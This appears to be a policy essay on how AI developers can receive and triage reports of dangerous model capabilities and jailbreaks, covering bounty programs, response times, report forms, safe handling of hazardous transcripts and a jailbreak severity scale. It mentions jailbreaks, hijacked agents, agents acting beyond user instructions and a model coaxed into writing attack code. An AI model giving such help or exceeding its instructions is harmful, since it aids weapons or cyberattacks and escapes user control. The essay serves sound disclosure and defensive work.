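> We accept reports that any version of our models that people can still use has helped with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons or with serious cyberattacks. You do not need to have bypassed a safeguard, and the behaviour does not need to occur every time. We also accept reports that an agent has acted beyond its user's instructions. We ask that you stop testing once you have seen the problem. You do not need to find out how far it goes or suggest a fix. If you are unsure whether your finding belongs here, you can send a short description without the dangerous details, and we will find the right team. Reports of bias, inaccuracy and offensive content should go through our general safety form.

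Under this clause, the channel would accept the microbiologist's report and the one about the unreliable jailbreak, but it would reject the report about the hiring tool. That report would also be lost unless someone reads submissions to the general form.

### Who may report and who may probe

The microbiologist was not looking for a flaw, so she would never have applied to a testing program. Programs that admit people by application reach those who already intend to attack a model but miss users who come across a problem during other work. Reputation requirements have a similar effect. Node.js, a widely used software project, announced the suspension of its bounty in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. It has also begun to require a minimum "Signal", HackerOne's score for the quality of a person's past reports. Such a score keeps out people who send junk, but a developer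 can't use it to judge a professor of virology who is reporting for the first time.

Open admission is riskier when the developer also invites people to test. If Anthropic opened its biology program to everyone, it would be paying strangers to collect answers to dangerous questions. People with bad intentions who were caught asking about pathogens could also claim to be working on a submission.

Anthropic requires its testers to open their accounts with an email alias issued by HackerOne. This should make it easier for staff to tell a participant's attack from a stranger's. The program also aims to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the jailbreaks. An open invitation would undermine that test, because the company would learn very little from an alarm if thousands of unknown people were attacking the model with permission.

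A developer can get most of the benefits of both approaches by separating reporting from probing. At the first level, anyone may report what they have already seen, using a form that is always open and requires no application or confidentiality agreement. The developer tells them to stop probing once they have noticed the problem. At the second level, the developer invites people it has vetted to look for more, and gives them separate accounts, a defined task, a contact and rules for handling what they find.

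When the microbiologist writes in, staff can run the further tests themselves or send them to someone at the second level. They might invite her to join that level if they need her expertise, but she shouldn't have to join before making her first report. Anthropic already has an open first level in its cyber program, but its nearest equivalent for biology is an email address.

With this separation, the developer no longer encourages people to break the rules, and an honest finder has a clear place to stop. The risk remains, because a person can still break the rules and describe the result as an accident, and the developer may be unable to tell.

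*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Appel and 32 others, describes a design for the open level. The developer provides an interface that lets outsiders report anonymously and keep talking to staff while staff reproduce and fix the flaw. Staff also use it to sort incoming reports. Many companies offer only an email address, which works poorly for both communication and sorting. The developer also publishes a policy with a broad scope, rules of engagement for testers and an exemption from liability for those who follow the rules. The paper includes designs for "flaw bounties", which would pay for reports of other flaws as well as security faults.

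Continued contact matters because an anonymous report is often incomplete. If staff cannot ask which version the finder used, they may have to close a report that was correct. Longpre and Appel name HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Humane Intelligence as platforms with suitable interfaces. People from all three organisations helped write the paper, so the endorsement carries somewhat less weight. A developer could also build the same functions itself.

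The design is less complete for weapons findings. To keep testing safe, the developer relies on rules of engagement for testers it may never identify. That is acceptable when someone is testing for biased answers, but when a test could produce a usable weapons procedure, the developer needs to know who is running it, so the vetted level is still necessary.

### How quickly to answer

Piao and colleagues review earlier research on bug hunters, which repeatedly finds frustration with delays, disputes over severity and too little feedback. In their own sample of policies, 65% of those that mention AI gave a concrete timeline for a response, compared with 31% of the others. The timelines vary widely. One vendor allowed itself 90 days, while another promised only to reply as soon as possible.

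Established software guidance gives several time limits, but they apply to different steps. ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard, covers a vendor's dealings with finders and the public, and its companion ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work of verifying and repairing a flaw. Both are more useful for deciding the order of work than for setting deadlines. CISA's policy template for US federal agencies sets a limit of three business days for acknowledging a report, and Anthropic promises the same for its security bounty. CERT/CC's 45 days run until publication, so they don't limit how long a report may go unread.

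Three business days is too slow for a possible weapons finding. If someone writes on a Friday evening, the developer could reply as late as Wednesday and still meet that deadline. A security practitioner interviewed in TechNadu's *Bug Bounty Programs* regards acknowledgement within 24 hours and a clear timeline for triage as the minimum. That is one person's opinion, but it is a better starting point, because a developer can acknowledge a report without deciding anything about the finding.

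The targets below are suggestions for a large developer. Triage gets more time than the first reply because staff may have to run a prompt many times and find a specialist to judge the answers.

| Step | Ordinary report | Urgent report |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic receipt with a tracking number | Immediately | Immediately |
| Reply from a named person | 1 business day | 4 hours, at any time of day |
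| First decision on validity, severity and responsible team | 5 business days | 24 hours |
| News for the finder | Every 2 weeks | Daily |
| Answer to an appeal | 30 days | 3 days |

The tracking number follows advice from the NCSC and AISI that reports should be easy to track and reproduce. The NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* points out that a dedicated address or web form also helps a report reach someone who can fix the problem. But an address won't do this if its owner lacks the right knowledge. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams to draw attention to their findings. A named owner would make such contacts unnecessary. The owner need not be a biologist or an exploit writer, but must be able to reach one and must remain responsible until the case closes.

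Someone also has to decide which reports are urgent, and the finder's own label is a poor guide. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the free data-transfer program curl, complains that people mark every report as critical, according to LWN, a news site for Linux and free software. A form can instead ask whether the method is already public, whether anyone has used it to cause harm, and whether it also works on other companies' models. A "yes" to any of these should send the report to the person on call, who needs the authority to wake a specialist and, in the worst case, to restrict a product.

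Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government became aware of their report and imposed export controls on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release. Anthropic could not check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. Its tests later indicated that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic does not say when it first received the report, so it is unclear whether faster triage would have prevented the suspension. But a developer in that position needs people who can assess a finding over a weekend.

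Anthropic has since said it is creating a team to monitor its "key" jailbreak channels around the clock, but it has not said which channels those are. If the team watches the HackerOne programs but not the two email addresses, the microbiologist's message could still wait until Monday. Anthropic has also promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class.

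Developers can repair some flaws quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker impersonate a user, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. This is close to the best case, because CAISI is a government body that already worked with OpenAI and its attack combined agent hijacking with conventional security flaws, which engineers know how to patch. An unknown person who reports a worrying biology transcript should expect a slower repair, but the developer has no good reason to take longer to reply to her.

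A small company cannot staff a desk all night, but it can put one person on call, state the hours when people actually read the inbox, and name an outside coordinator for emergencies.

### Appeals and the four measures

Outsiders often cannot verify a finding about a hosted model, so they need a way to appeal when the developer rejects it. FAR.AI has contacts at the companies, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that while developers listen to its findings, they still dispute the severity, set the timetable for changes alone and don't guarantee that they will act.

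An appeal is part of one of the four measures that Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked developers to adopt in August 2026:

- Confidentiality agreements should protect harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed period. They should also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers.
- Each developer should publish the criteria for a severe jailbreak, in enough detail for a specialist to tell whether a finding meets them. If the developer grades reports itself, an independent expert should ideally hear appeals. Senior management would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the company would count such decisions in published statistics.
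- Reporting routes should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, including both CBRN and cyber.
- Developers should regularly share data on jailbreaks, and on defences against them, with each other.

Gleave has a stake here because FAR.AI tests models for developers and would benefit if they relied more on outsiders. That is a reason to examine the details of these measures, though most of them would help people with no connection to FAR.AI at least as much.

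The appeal is the most original of the four. Cattell and colleagues propose that a panel settle the dispute, while here the developer may overrule the expert but must count how often it does so. Companies may find this easier to accept because they keep control of their models. But if a developer had only three appeals a year, the count would reveal little. The developer could also publish a short reason for each overruling, without the technical details.

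Year-round reporting channels are easier to provide because a company with a monitored inbox can keep it open at little extra cost. However, it will need specialists on call for every kind of harm it lists.

### What pay buys, and what it attracts

Piao and colleagues review earlier research which found that bounties increase the number of vulnerabilities reported, often at a lower cost than internal security work. Bounties also let a company direct attention to the product it is most worried about, but they do not guarantee that the most important flaws are reported. Sophos, a security firm whose bounty offers up to $80,000, says results can skew towards less severe issues. It also says that valid reports have always been a fairly small share of the total, and that AI has made this problem much worse.

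Curl's recent history shows how quickly worthless reports can become a problem. The project started its bounty in April 2019 and ended it in January 2026. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes him as saying that worthless AI-written submissions, or "slop", took a serious mental toll and were sometimes slow to disprove. LWN reports that he had tried several remedies. A form asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Naming them in public helped a little, but not enough.

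The reports then improved, and Stenberg dates what he calls "high quality chaos" from about March 2026. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes him as saying in May that security reports were better than ever but were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day. He was working longer hours than ever before. *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of another of his posts, states that about 15–16% of the reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities and that nearly all showed signs of AI assistance.

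So ending the payments did not reduce the number of reports. It may have discouraged some of the worst ones, but AI tools were improving during the same months, so the two effects are hard to separate. Even at the better rate, roughly five in six reports did not lead to a confirmed vulnerability.

The money for repairs can also run out. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, has paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that 80% of its payouts went to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them. HackerOne announced the pause and said AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them. Node.js, which had relied on the fund since 2016, had to suspend its own rewards.

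AI developers have far more money than curl's small team, but they are likely to be limited by the number of specialists who can check reports. A programmer can often disprove a false report about curl by running the code, but only someone with the right training can judge whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. The best AI-written fakes will sound plausible, and a single one could occupy that specialist for a day.

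Refusing all AI-assisted reports of dangerous capabilities would be a mistake, even though it would be the simplest answer. Curl's experience suggests that a ban would soon exclude most of the good reports, and people would stop declaring their use of AI anyway. Google stopped accepting AI reports in March 2026, according to Privacy Guides, whose brief account does not say which of Google's programs this affected.

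Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes how bounty companies are introducing stricter vetting and automated filters. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, warns against dismissing AI-written reports outright. She has a commercial interest, but Stenberg, who had good reason to be hostile, also found that quality had risen. Filters can remove duplicates and reports about the wrong product, but the final decision on a weapons claim should not be left to them. Each automated system that reads the claim may also keep another copy of it.

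When Anthropic's AI tools find flaws in other people's software, the company aims to have a person review each report, to suggest fixes where possible and to send no more reports than the maintainers can handle. A developer could ask the same of anyone who submits findings in bulk, but should not ask first-time reporters for fixes.

### Contests, standing channels and the black market

In a short contest, the developer picks the dates, so it can have graders ready and direct all the effort at one target. The target may be a safeguard that hasn't been deployed yet, like the classifiers Anthropic tested in its Claude 3.7 Sonnet round. If many skilled people attack the safeguard for a month and fail, the developer has some evidence that it is hard to defeat. But someone who finds a jailbreak two weeks after the contest ends needs a standing channel to report it.

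A standing channel catches late findings and keeps working as models and methods change. It shows less clearly than a contest how strong the safeguards are, because a quiet month may mean only that few people were trying. A developer that can afford both should run contests before major releases and keep the standing channel open throughout. If it can afford only one, it should choose the standing channel, because without it someone who finds a problem may have no private way to report it.

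Another argument for paying, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute to Anthropic, is that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on a black market. They give no example of such a sale or its price, so it is hard to say how large a bounty would have to be to compete. Such a researcher might also take the bounty and then sell the jailbreak anyway.

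There is better evidence that people post their findings publicly, and money is only part of the reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers publish on X instead of accepting a confidentiality agreement that never expires. When OpenAI advertised its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, critics on the forum Hacker News objected mainly to its confidentiality requirement and to the lack of recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission. One person wrote that the work was within their interests but that signing an agreement was "a lot to ask". These comments come from people who chose to complain. A larger reward would not address their objections, but prompt replies, public credit and permission to publish eventually might.

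In Piao and colleagues' study, 13 vendors priced AI flaws separately. Nine of them paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional one. Capability reports have no price, and a fixed price would be hard to set before anyone knows what the model can do.

A discretionary award after triage would suit them better. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets, whose company sells flaw bounty programs, argue for bounties as a way to encourage people to look for problems. That encouragement needs care when the problems involve weapons. If an award grows with the amount of dangerous detail in a report, finders will keep asking the model for more. The developer could instead base the award on how much the report helped its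 staff, and state in advance that the microbiologist will receive no less for having stopped at the first worrying answer.

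## Writing a report that can be checked without spreading the danger

The people who read a capability report have to check it without having seen the behaviour. For most software flaws, the finder helps them by sending everything she has. The microbiologist's strongest evidence is her transcript, but it could also help someone make a weapon. Staff can still do much of the early work with facts that are safe to email.

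### What the triage team needs

Longpre and colleagues found that developers need more than a model's name. Two people who both say they used Claude may have used different versions or modes, behind different filters. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), also recommends stating the temperature (a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary) and any instructions the model received before the question.

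People using a public website often can't see these settings, so a form should accept "unknown" as an answer. Otherwise they may guess, and a wrong version number could lead staff to test the wrong model.

| Item | Why staff need it | What the microbiologist might write |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Behaviour changes between versions | The name on the screen; exact version unknown |
| Access route | Filters and hidden instructions differ between products | Public website, paid account |
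| Date, time and session identifier | Staff can find the exchange in their own logs | Day, hour, time zone and conversation number |
| Settings | A different setup may give a different answer | Defaults, no custom instructions |
| Observed and expected behaviour | Staff can tell a fault from a feature | It corrected a procedure that I expected it to refuse to discuss |
| Policy violated | The team that owns the policy can take the case | None that I know of |
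| Frequency | Staff know how many times to try before giving up | One conversation out of one |
| Who could be harmed | Staff can choose the right specialist | The public, if someone built a weapon |
| Other models tried | Other developers may have the same problem | None |
| Who else knows | A method already in public needs a faster response | Nobody |

Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that the last item is critical for setting priorities, but of the forms surveyed, only CERT/CC's and Google's collected it.

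Two other questions on the report form can backfire. If the form requires a researcher to name other affected models, she may put the same dangerous question to several more chatbots, so it should ask only which models she has already tried. Asking which written policy applies may frighten her out of reporting, because the most relevant rule could be the one that forbids users to work on weapons, and she would seem to accuse herself by citing it.

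### The flaw report schema and the FLARE-AI form

Longpre, Appel and their co-authors proposed a standard AI Flaw Report in 2025. According to Longpre and Appel's summary, each report identifies the system, gives timestamps, and describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. Tags help the recipient decide what to fix first. Software fills in some fields on submission, and others are optional. If the flaw concerns a model's output, the reporter should add statistics on how often relevant prompts produce the bad output.

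The template comes with good-faith rules, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) lists as doing no harm to users, safeguarding privacy and reporting responsibly. These rules limit what evidence is acceptable. For example, a researcher whose agent opens a stranger's medical file can say what kind of file it was and leave out the contents.

FLARE-AI, the open-source form that Longpre and colleagues released with their survey of existing systems, turns the template into eight steps. In the first step, the reporter answers three yes-or-no questions:

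- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

Answering "yes" to the last question stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The answers to the other two questions sort the report into one of four types: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The microbiologist would answer that nobody has been harmed yet but someone could misuse what she found. That would presumably make hers a vulnerability report, but she doesn't have to choose the type herself.

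The second step covers her contact details, which are optional, and the affected system. Later steps cover impact, description, evidence and any plans to publish. Her earlier answers determine which questions she sees. Questions about an attacker's resources and goals appear only if she has said malicious use is possible. If she selects psychological harm, she gets narrower choices such as harassment. Once she names a product, the form displays the policies that may apply to it, under the label "potential policy violations". The designers added the word "potential" after hearing that the original label implied the reporter was admitting wrongdoing.

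In the eighth step, she downloads the finished report and chooses who should receive it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) said at the July launch that delivery worked for only a few organisations. She can still send the file herself.

### Easy to send or easy to act on

The 49 experts who advised on FLARE-AI between June and August 2025 disagreed about how much the form should ask. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. They wanted a short form because they expected a long one to discourage people from reporting. The developers who would receive the reports wanted more detail, such as a session identifier.

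Longpre and colleagues compromised by requiring six fields and offering up to 30. The required fields are an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. The form highlights optional questions that would help the recipient and lets reporters answer "unknown" to technical ones. The advisers also moved the kind of impact ahead of the description, so that the reporter's choice guides what they write. Reporters rate severity separately for one person and for society, since a flaw such as subtle misinformation may look minor in one conversation but serious across millions.

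This is a sensible design, but there is little evidence for it. The team fixed confusing terms and missing options that came up in the trial sessions. Nobody has yet measured whether people send more reports or whether developers handle them faster, and Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future work.

The short version also omits much of what developers asked for, because session identifiers, reproduction steps and frequency are all optional. Staff can ask for them later only if the reporter has left contact details. A developer designing its own form could reasonably require the access route too, since almost everyone knows whether they used a website or an app and can answer in a few seconds.

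Long forms used to discourage people who hadn't done the work. They no longer do, because an AI tool can fill in 30 fields as easily as six. Limiting the number of reports can block serious ones. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, citing the Financial Times, Apple capped submissions after a flood of poor AI-generated reports. The Italian startup Bynario then found a serious flaw in macOS and could not submit it, although Apple later got in touch.

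A session identifier is a better filter for fabricated reports because staff can use it to confirm in the developer's logs that the conversation took place before they ask a specialist to review it. A transcript invented by an AI tool may be plausible, but it will have no matching conversation in the logs.

### A behaviour that appears 12 times in 40

Suppose a researcher finds that a safeguard sometimes fails. To measure how often, she uses a test request that the safeguard should block but whose answer would be harmless. She sends it in 40 new conversations, and the model answers in 12 of them, or 30%.

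Another 40 attempts would probably give a slightly different count, so she should report a range as well. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate one. For an observed rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.3 and n = 40, this gives 0.318 ± 0.137, or about 18% to 45%. ISED recommends such intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a range of 74% to 89%, which describes how it would do on similar questions. The researcher repeated a single request, so her range covers only that request and may not hold for a reworded one.

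OpenAI's rule for hijacked agents is that the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time", but its announcement does not specify the number of attempts. This researcher's finding would fail if a developer applied the same threshold, and probably not because of bad luck, since even the top of her range is below 50%.

But a person seeking dangerous help can try again. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). At the two ends of her range, that chance would be about 63% and 95%.

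The chance of success over several attempts depends on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose the developer keeps half of users on a version of the model that answers 60% of the time and the other half on a version that never answers. The average rate is still 30%, but half of all users would never succeed, and the chance that a random user succeeds within five attempts falls to about 49%. If attempts are independent at a 30% rate but the developer suspends the account after two, the chance of success is 51%, unless the person opens another account.

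Retrying also helps only someone who can recognise a good answer. A person who asks for attack code can run it to see whether it works. A novice who asks about a pathogen may get four wrong answers and one right one, with no safe way to tell which is right.

A 50% threshold makes more sense for hijacked agents, since the victim doesn't keep repeating the task for the attacker's benefit. But an attacker who plants the same text where thousands of agents will read it can hijack many of them even at a much lower success rate. For misuse by the user, a developer should estimate the chance of success within a realistic number of attempts. It can still require a minimum rate for payment, but it shouldn't reject a report of weapons help because the behaviour is intermittent. A model that gives such help only 5% of the time has a better than even chance of giving it at least once in 14 independent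 attempts.

The same calculation applies when staff try to reproduce a finding. If the true rate is 30%, three attempts will all fail about a third of the time, and a reviewer who stops there would close a valid report. Ten attempts reduce that chance to about 3%. If the rate is at the bottom of the researcher's range, staff need about 15 attempts to reduce it to 5%.

Small samples leave the true success rate uncertain. Four successes in ten attempts give a range of roughly 17% to 69%, so the true rate could be above or below a 50% threshold. The same formula gives a range of 21% to 100% for one success in one attempt, but this is misleading because, among millions of users, a few will succeed on their first attempt even if the true rate is very low, and those are the people who write in.

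The microbiologist should report the one conversation she had and let the developer measure how often the model gives a dangerous answer. She has no harmless test request, so if she made 40 attempts as well, at a rate of 30% she would end up with 12 more dangerous answers on her computer.

### Sending the dangerous part

One clear answer is enough to justify a report. If the microbiologist asks follow-up questions to strengthen her evidence, she will help complete the procedure that worries her. She also shouldn't test the instructions in her laboratory.

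Her first message can leave out everything hazardous. The following is an illustration:

> On 14 September, at about 15:00 UTC, I used your chatbot on its public website to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. It gave me corrections that I could not have found in the literature and that I believe would help someone make a biological weapon. I did not try to get round any safeguard. This happened in the only conversation I had on the subject, and I have stopped. I am a microbiologist working in this field. I have told nobody else and have not tried other models. The conversation identifier is below. I have left out the procedure and the model's answer. If you need them, please tell me who would read them and how to send them.

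Staff can rank this message, find the conversation and call a biologist without learning what the procedure was. A subject line such as "possible weapons-related finding" would help them notice it, but she shouldn't name the pathogen there, because email subjects appear in notifications and search results. She should also copy the conversation's identifier instead of creating a sharing link, which might let anyone who has the link read the transcript.

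If the developer needs the transcript, it should provide an upload page or a public encryption key so that only a few named people can open the file. Ordinary web encryption, which FLARE-AI uses for its communications, protects a message in transit but leaves readable copies at both ends. The researcher shouldn't paste the transcript into another AI tool to summarise or redact it, because that would give another company a copy.

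Redaction works best when the reader knows what kind of material was removed and whether the conclusions depend on it. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biosecurity risks, decides what to remove from its reports by checking a reference list called the BioTIER refusal set, consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. It then states whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions. A researcher working alone has no such group to consult, but she can still explain how her cuts affect her conclusions. If she writes "I removed two sentences that correct a step in the procedure, and my conclusion depends on them", the developer's staff will know that an expert has to see the original.

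In a bypass report, the hazardous part may be the technique itself, which the developer usually needs. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, says in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) that it will try to give developers specific, reproducible examples, sometimes in more detail than it gives the public. It may hold back some of the attack texts so that it can later check whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the examples. It may also withhold details that would enable someone to produce dangerous CBRN materials, especially when the model is open-weight and nobody can patch it.

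ISED distinguishes three audiences for sensitive results: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. It would share weapons-related test data only with vetted recipients who need it for a legitimate purpose. The same principle applies to the developer's own staff. The person who sorts incoming reports needs the summary, the biologist needs the model's answer, and the engineer may need only the request that produced it. If all three work from one ticket with the transcript attached, anyone with access to the ticketing system can read the transcript, so the developer should store it separately and log who opens it.

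FLARE-AI, a standard reporting tool, is designed to send only public information to incident databases and full technical details to developers. But the linked-data version of its report also contains a complete copy of the original entries, for recipients whose software can't read the new format. Someone who deletes a dangerous passage from the visible description has to delete it from that copy too, so it is safer never to type it into the form. Child-safety experts similarly advised the FLARE-AI team to send the evidence only to the proper authorities and a sanitised report to everyone else.

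Both sides should agree early on when to delete their copies. The following periods are suggestions:

- The researcher keeps one encrypted copy until the developer confirms that it has found or received the evidence and any appeal is over. She then deletes it, along with screenshots and backups.
- The developer deletes the model's dangerous answers within 90 days of closing the case, unless the law requires it to keep them.
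- The developer may keep the request itself in a restricted set of tests, so that staff can check whether later versions give the same help.
- Both keep the harmless summary, the dates and the decision.

A researcher may hesitate to delete a transcript that is her only proof, in case the developer later denies the finding. Before deleting it, she can compute its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer or a neutral third party has kept a copy, she can later use the hash to show that it is the file she reported. The hash is no help if every copy has been deleted, because the transcript can't be recreated from it.

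### Verifying the claim

The developer can now check the microbiologist's claim without asking her to get another dangerous answer from the model. Staff use the session identifier to find the conversation and confirm which model, settings and filters were in use. They then give the answer to a specialist, who judges whether it is accurate and complete enough to be useful. The specialist's review is important because a model can produce fluent instructions that would fail, and a finder without the right training could easily believe they would work.

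Next, staff repeat the request in a closed environment, enough times to estimate how often the model helps. They should run it with the public safeguards on and again with them off. SecureBio requests versions without safety filters or safety training because they show what the model could do if someone defeated its protections. If the model helps both times, its safeguards failed to catch the request. If it helps only with the safeguards off, staff should look for something unusual in the original conversation that they haven't reproduced.

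The specialist can also test the model on related questions from an existing private set with known answers. This shows whether the model is good at the whole subject or got one answer right by chance, and nobody has to extend the procedure in the transcript. A company without a biologist could ask an outside evaluator to run the test. SecureBio reports performance as summary statistics and doesn't give developers the solutions to its private tests, so the company would get a score without handling more hazardous text. A security coordinator is less suited to this part. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts from CERT/CC and an AI security team review the reports they receive through FLARE-AI. These experts specialize in cybersecurity, so they would need a biologist for this case.

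Sometimes staff can't find a log because the user deleted the conversation or ran an open-weight model on her own computer. They can then ask for facts that aren't dangerous in themselves, such as the exact name of the downloaded file, the settings and the general type of problem the model solved, and use these to run their own tests on the same model. If the tests don't reproduce the result, the specialist can speak to the microbiologist and, as a last resort, accept the existing transcript by the secure route.

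Whether or not staff reproduce the finding, they should tell the researcher how many attempts they made, on which model version, and whether a specialist read the answer. "We could not reproduce this" means little after three attempts on a newer model, and she can't challenge that conclusion unless she knows how they reached it.

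## Judging how severe a report is

Once staff have confirmed that a model gave the help a researcher describes, they have to decide how severe the problem is. Their decision affects how fast engineers work on it, whom the developer warns and, in a bounty program, how much the researcher earns. Software vendors usually start from a CVSS score, but CVSS was designed to rate flaws in software and doesn't measure how much harm someone could do with a model's help.

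FIRST, which maintains CVSS, says in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) that the base score reflects qualities of a vulnerability that are "constant over time and across user environments". A fault that lets strangers run code on a server without logging in does so whoever they are and whatever other tools they have. The harm from a model's answer depends much more on who receives it. A guide to a well-known attack doesn't help a criminal who can already buy software that carries it out, but a guide to a method nobody else knows may help him a lot. The microbiologist's finding would score 0 under CVSS, because it involved no security breach.

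To judge severity, staff need to know both whether a model can complete a dangerous task and what the same person could have done without it (the counterfactual baseline). *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and working out the consequences. A test of a model's hacking ability identifies a hazard but provides only part of the information needed to estimate its frequency.

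*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a claim of capability gain should also identify the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. The claim should also cover the human work and physical constraints that remain, and whether the same ability might help defenders. The microbiologist could write that the model replaced troubleshooting that normally requires a specialist, but that an attacker would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill.

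### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale for rating how severe cyber jailbreaks are. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives software developers access to a powerful Anthropic model so that they can find and patch bugs. Anthropic wants to give developers and governments common terms for discussing jailbreaks. Chema Alonso, a Spanish security specialist, thinks the scale would also be useful in research. He writes in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (El lado del mal, 2026) that many papers test a jailbreak only against standard sets of blocked prompts, which makes its real impact hard to judge.

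Staff score each jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker. Ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly it could become a real-world problem.

Capability gain is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners, public attack software and other AI models. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and whose misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a model lists 200 suspected flaws in a program and only three are real, the attacker still needs the judgment to tell which three.

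Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack that a technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. Breadth matters partly because many attacks take several steps, and a jailbreak that unlocks only one of them may leave the attacker stuck at the next.

Ease of weaponization measures how easily an attacker who already has a jailbreak technique can turn it into a running attack. In Anthropic's first outline of the criteria, which Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reproduces, a jailbreak scores high if it works with a single prompt or on the first or second try, and low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries. This axis concerns skill in handling language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak that needs 50 carefully worded prompts may still let a professional hacker do something new, so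 it could score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A jailbreak gets the full score if it has been published or is so easy to find that it might as well have been. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

Staff add the four scores, and the total gives a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so a CJS-4 finding is far more than twice as serious as a CJS-2.

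Two rules limit the arithmetic. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the computed level is a floor. Staff may raise it but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- A single output is severe enough to demand a response, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
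- No repair is likely soon, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model.
- The jailbreak combines with other unrepaired findings to create a materially worse risk.

The floor prevents a manager from downgrading a finding because its total is embarrassing. It gives less protection earlier, when someone has to decide whether an output "significantly accelerates" an expert. How strictly they judge this could change the total.

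Adding the scores also lets a high score on one axis offset a low score on another. A technique that gives attackers only slight help, but is broad, easy to use and already public, could reach the same total as one that gives them expert-level help but is narrow, laborious and secret. Under Anthropic's rules, staff could raise the second technique's rating but not lower the first's.

### The same flaw at two dates

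Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool built into many programs. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks an AI model into finding the flaw. Two versions of the example are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw then, while the third is set today.

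| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbroken model does | Identifies Log4Shell | Identifies Log4Shell |
| What an attacker has without it | Nothing that can find the flaw | Public descriptions and scanners that detect it |
| Capability gain | Above zero | Zero |
| Result | Staff score the remaining axes and reach a higher level | Scoring stops at CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing in both columns, but the level changes because the tools around it have improved. The example also shows why staff need to be able to raise a level. If the 2021 jailbreak had found only Log4Shell, it would have scored 0 for breadth, even though the flaw put a large part of the internet at risk. A new critical flaw in widely used software is the first of Anthropic's reasons for going above the computed level.

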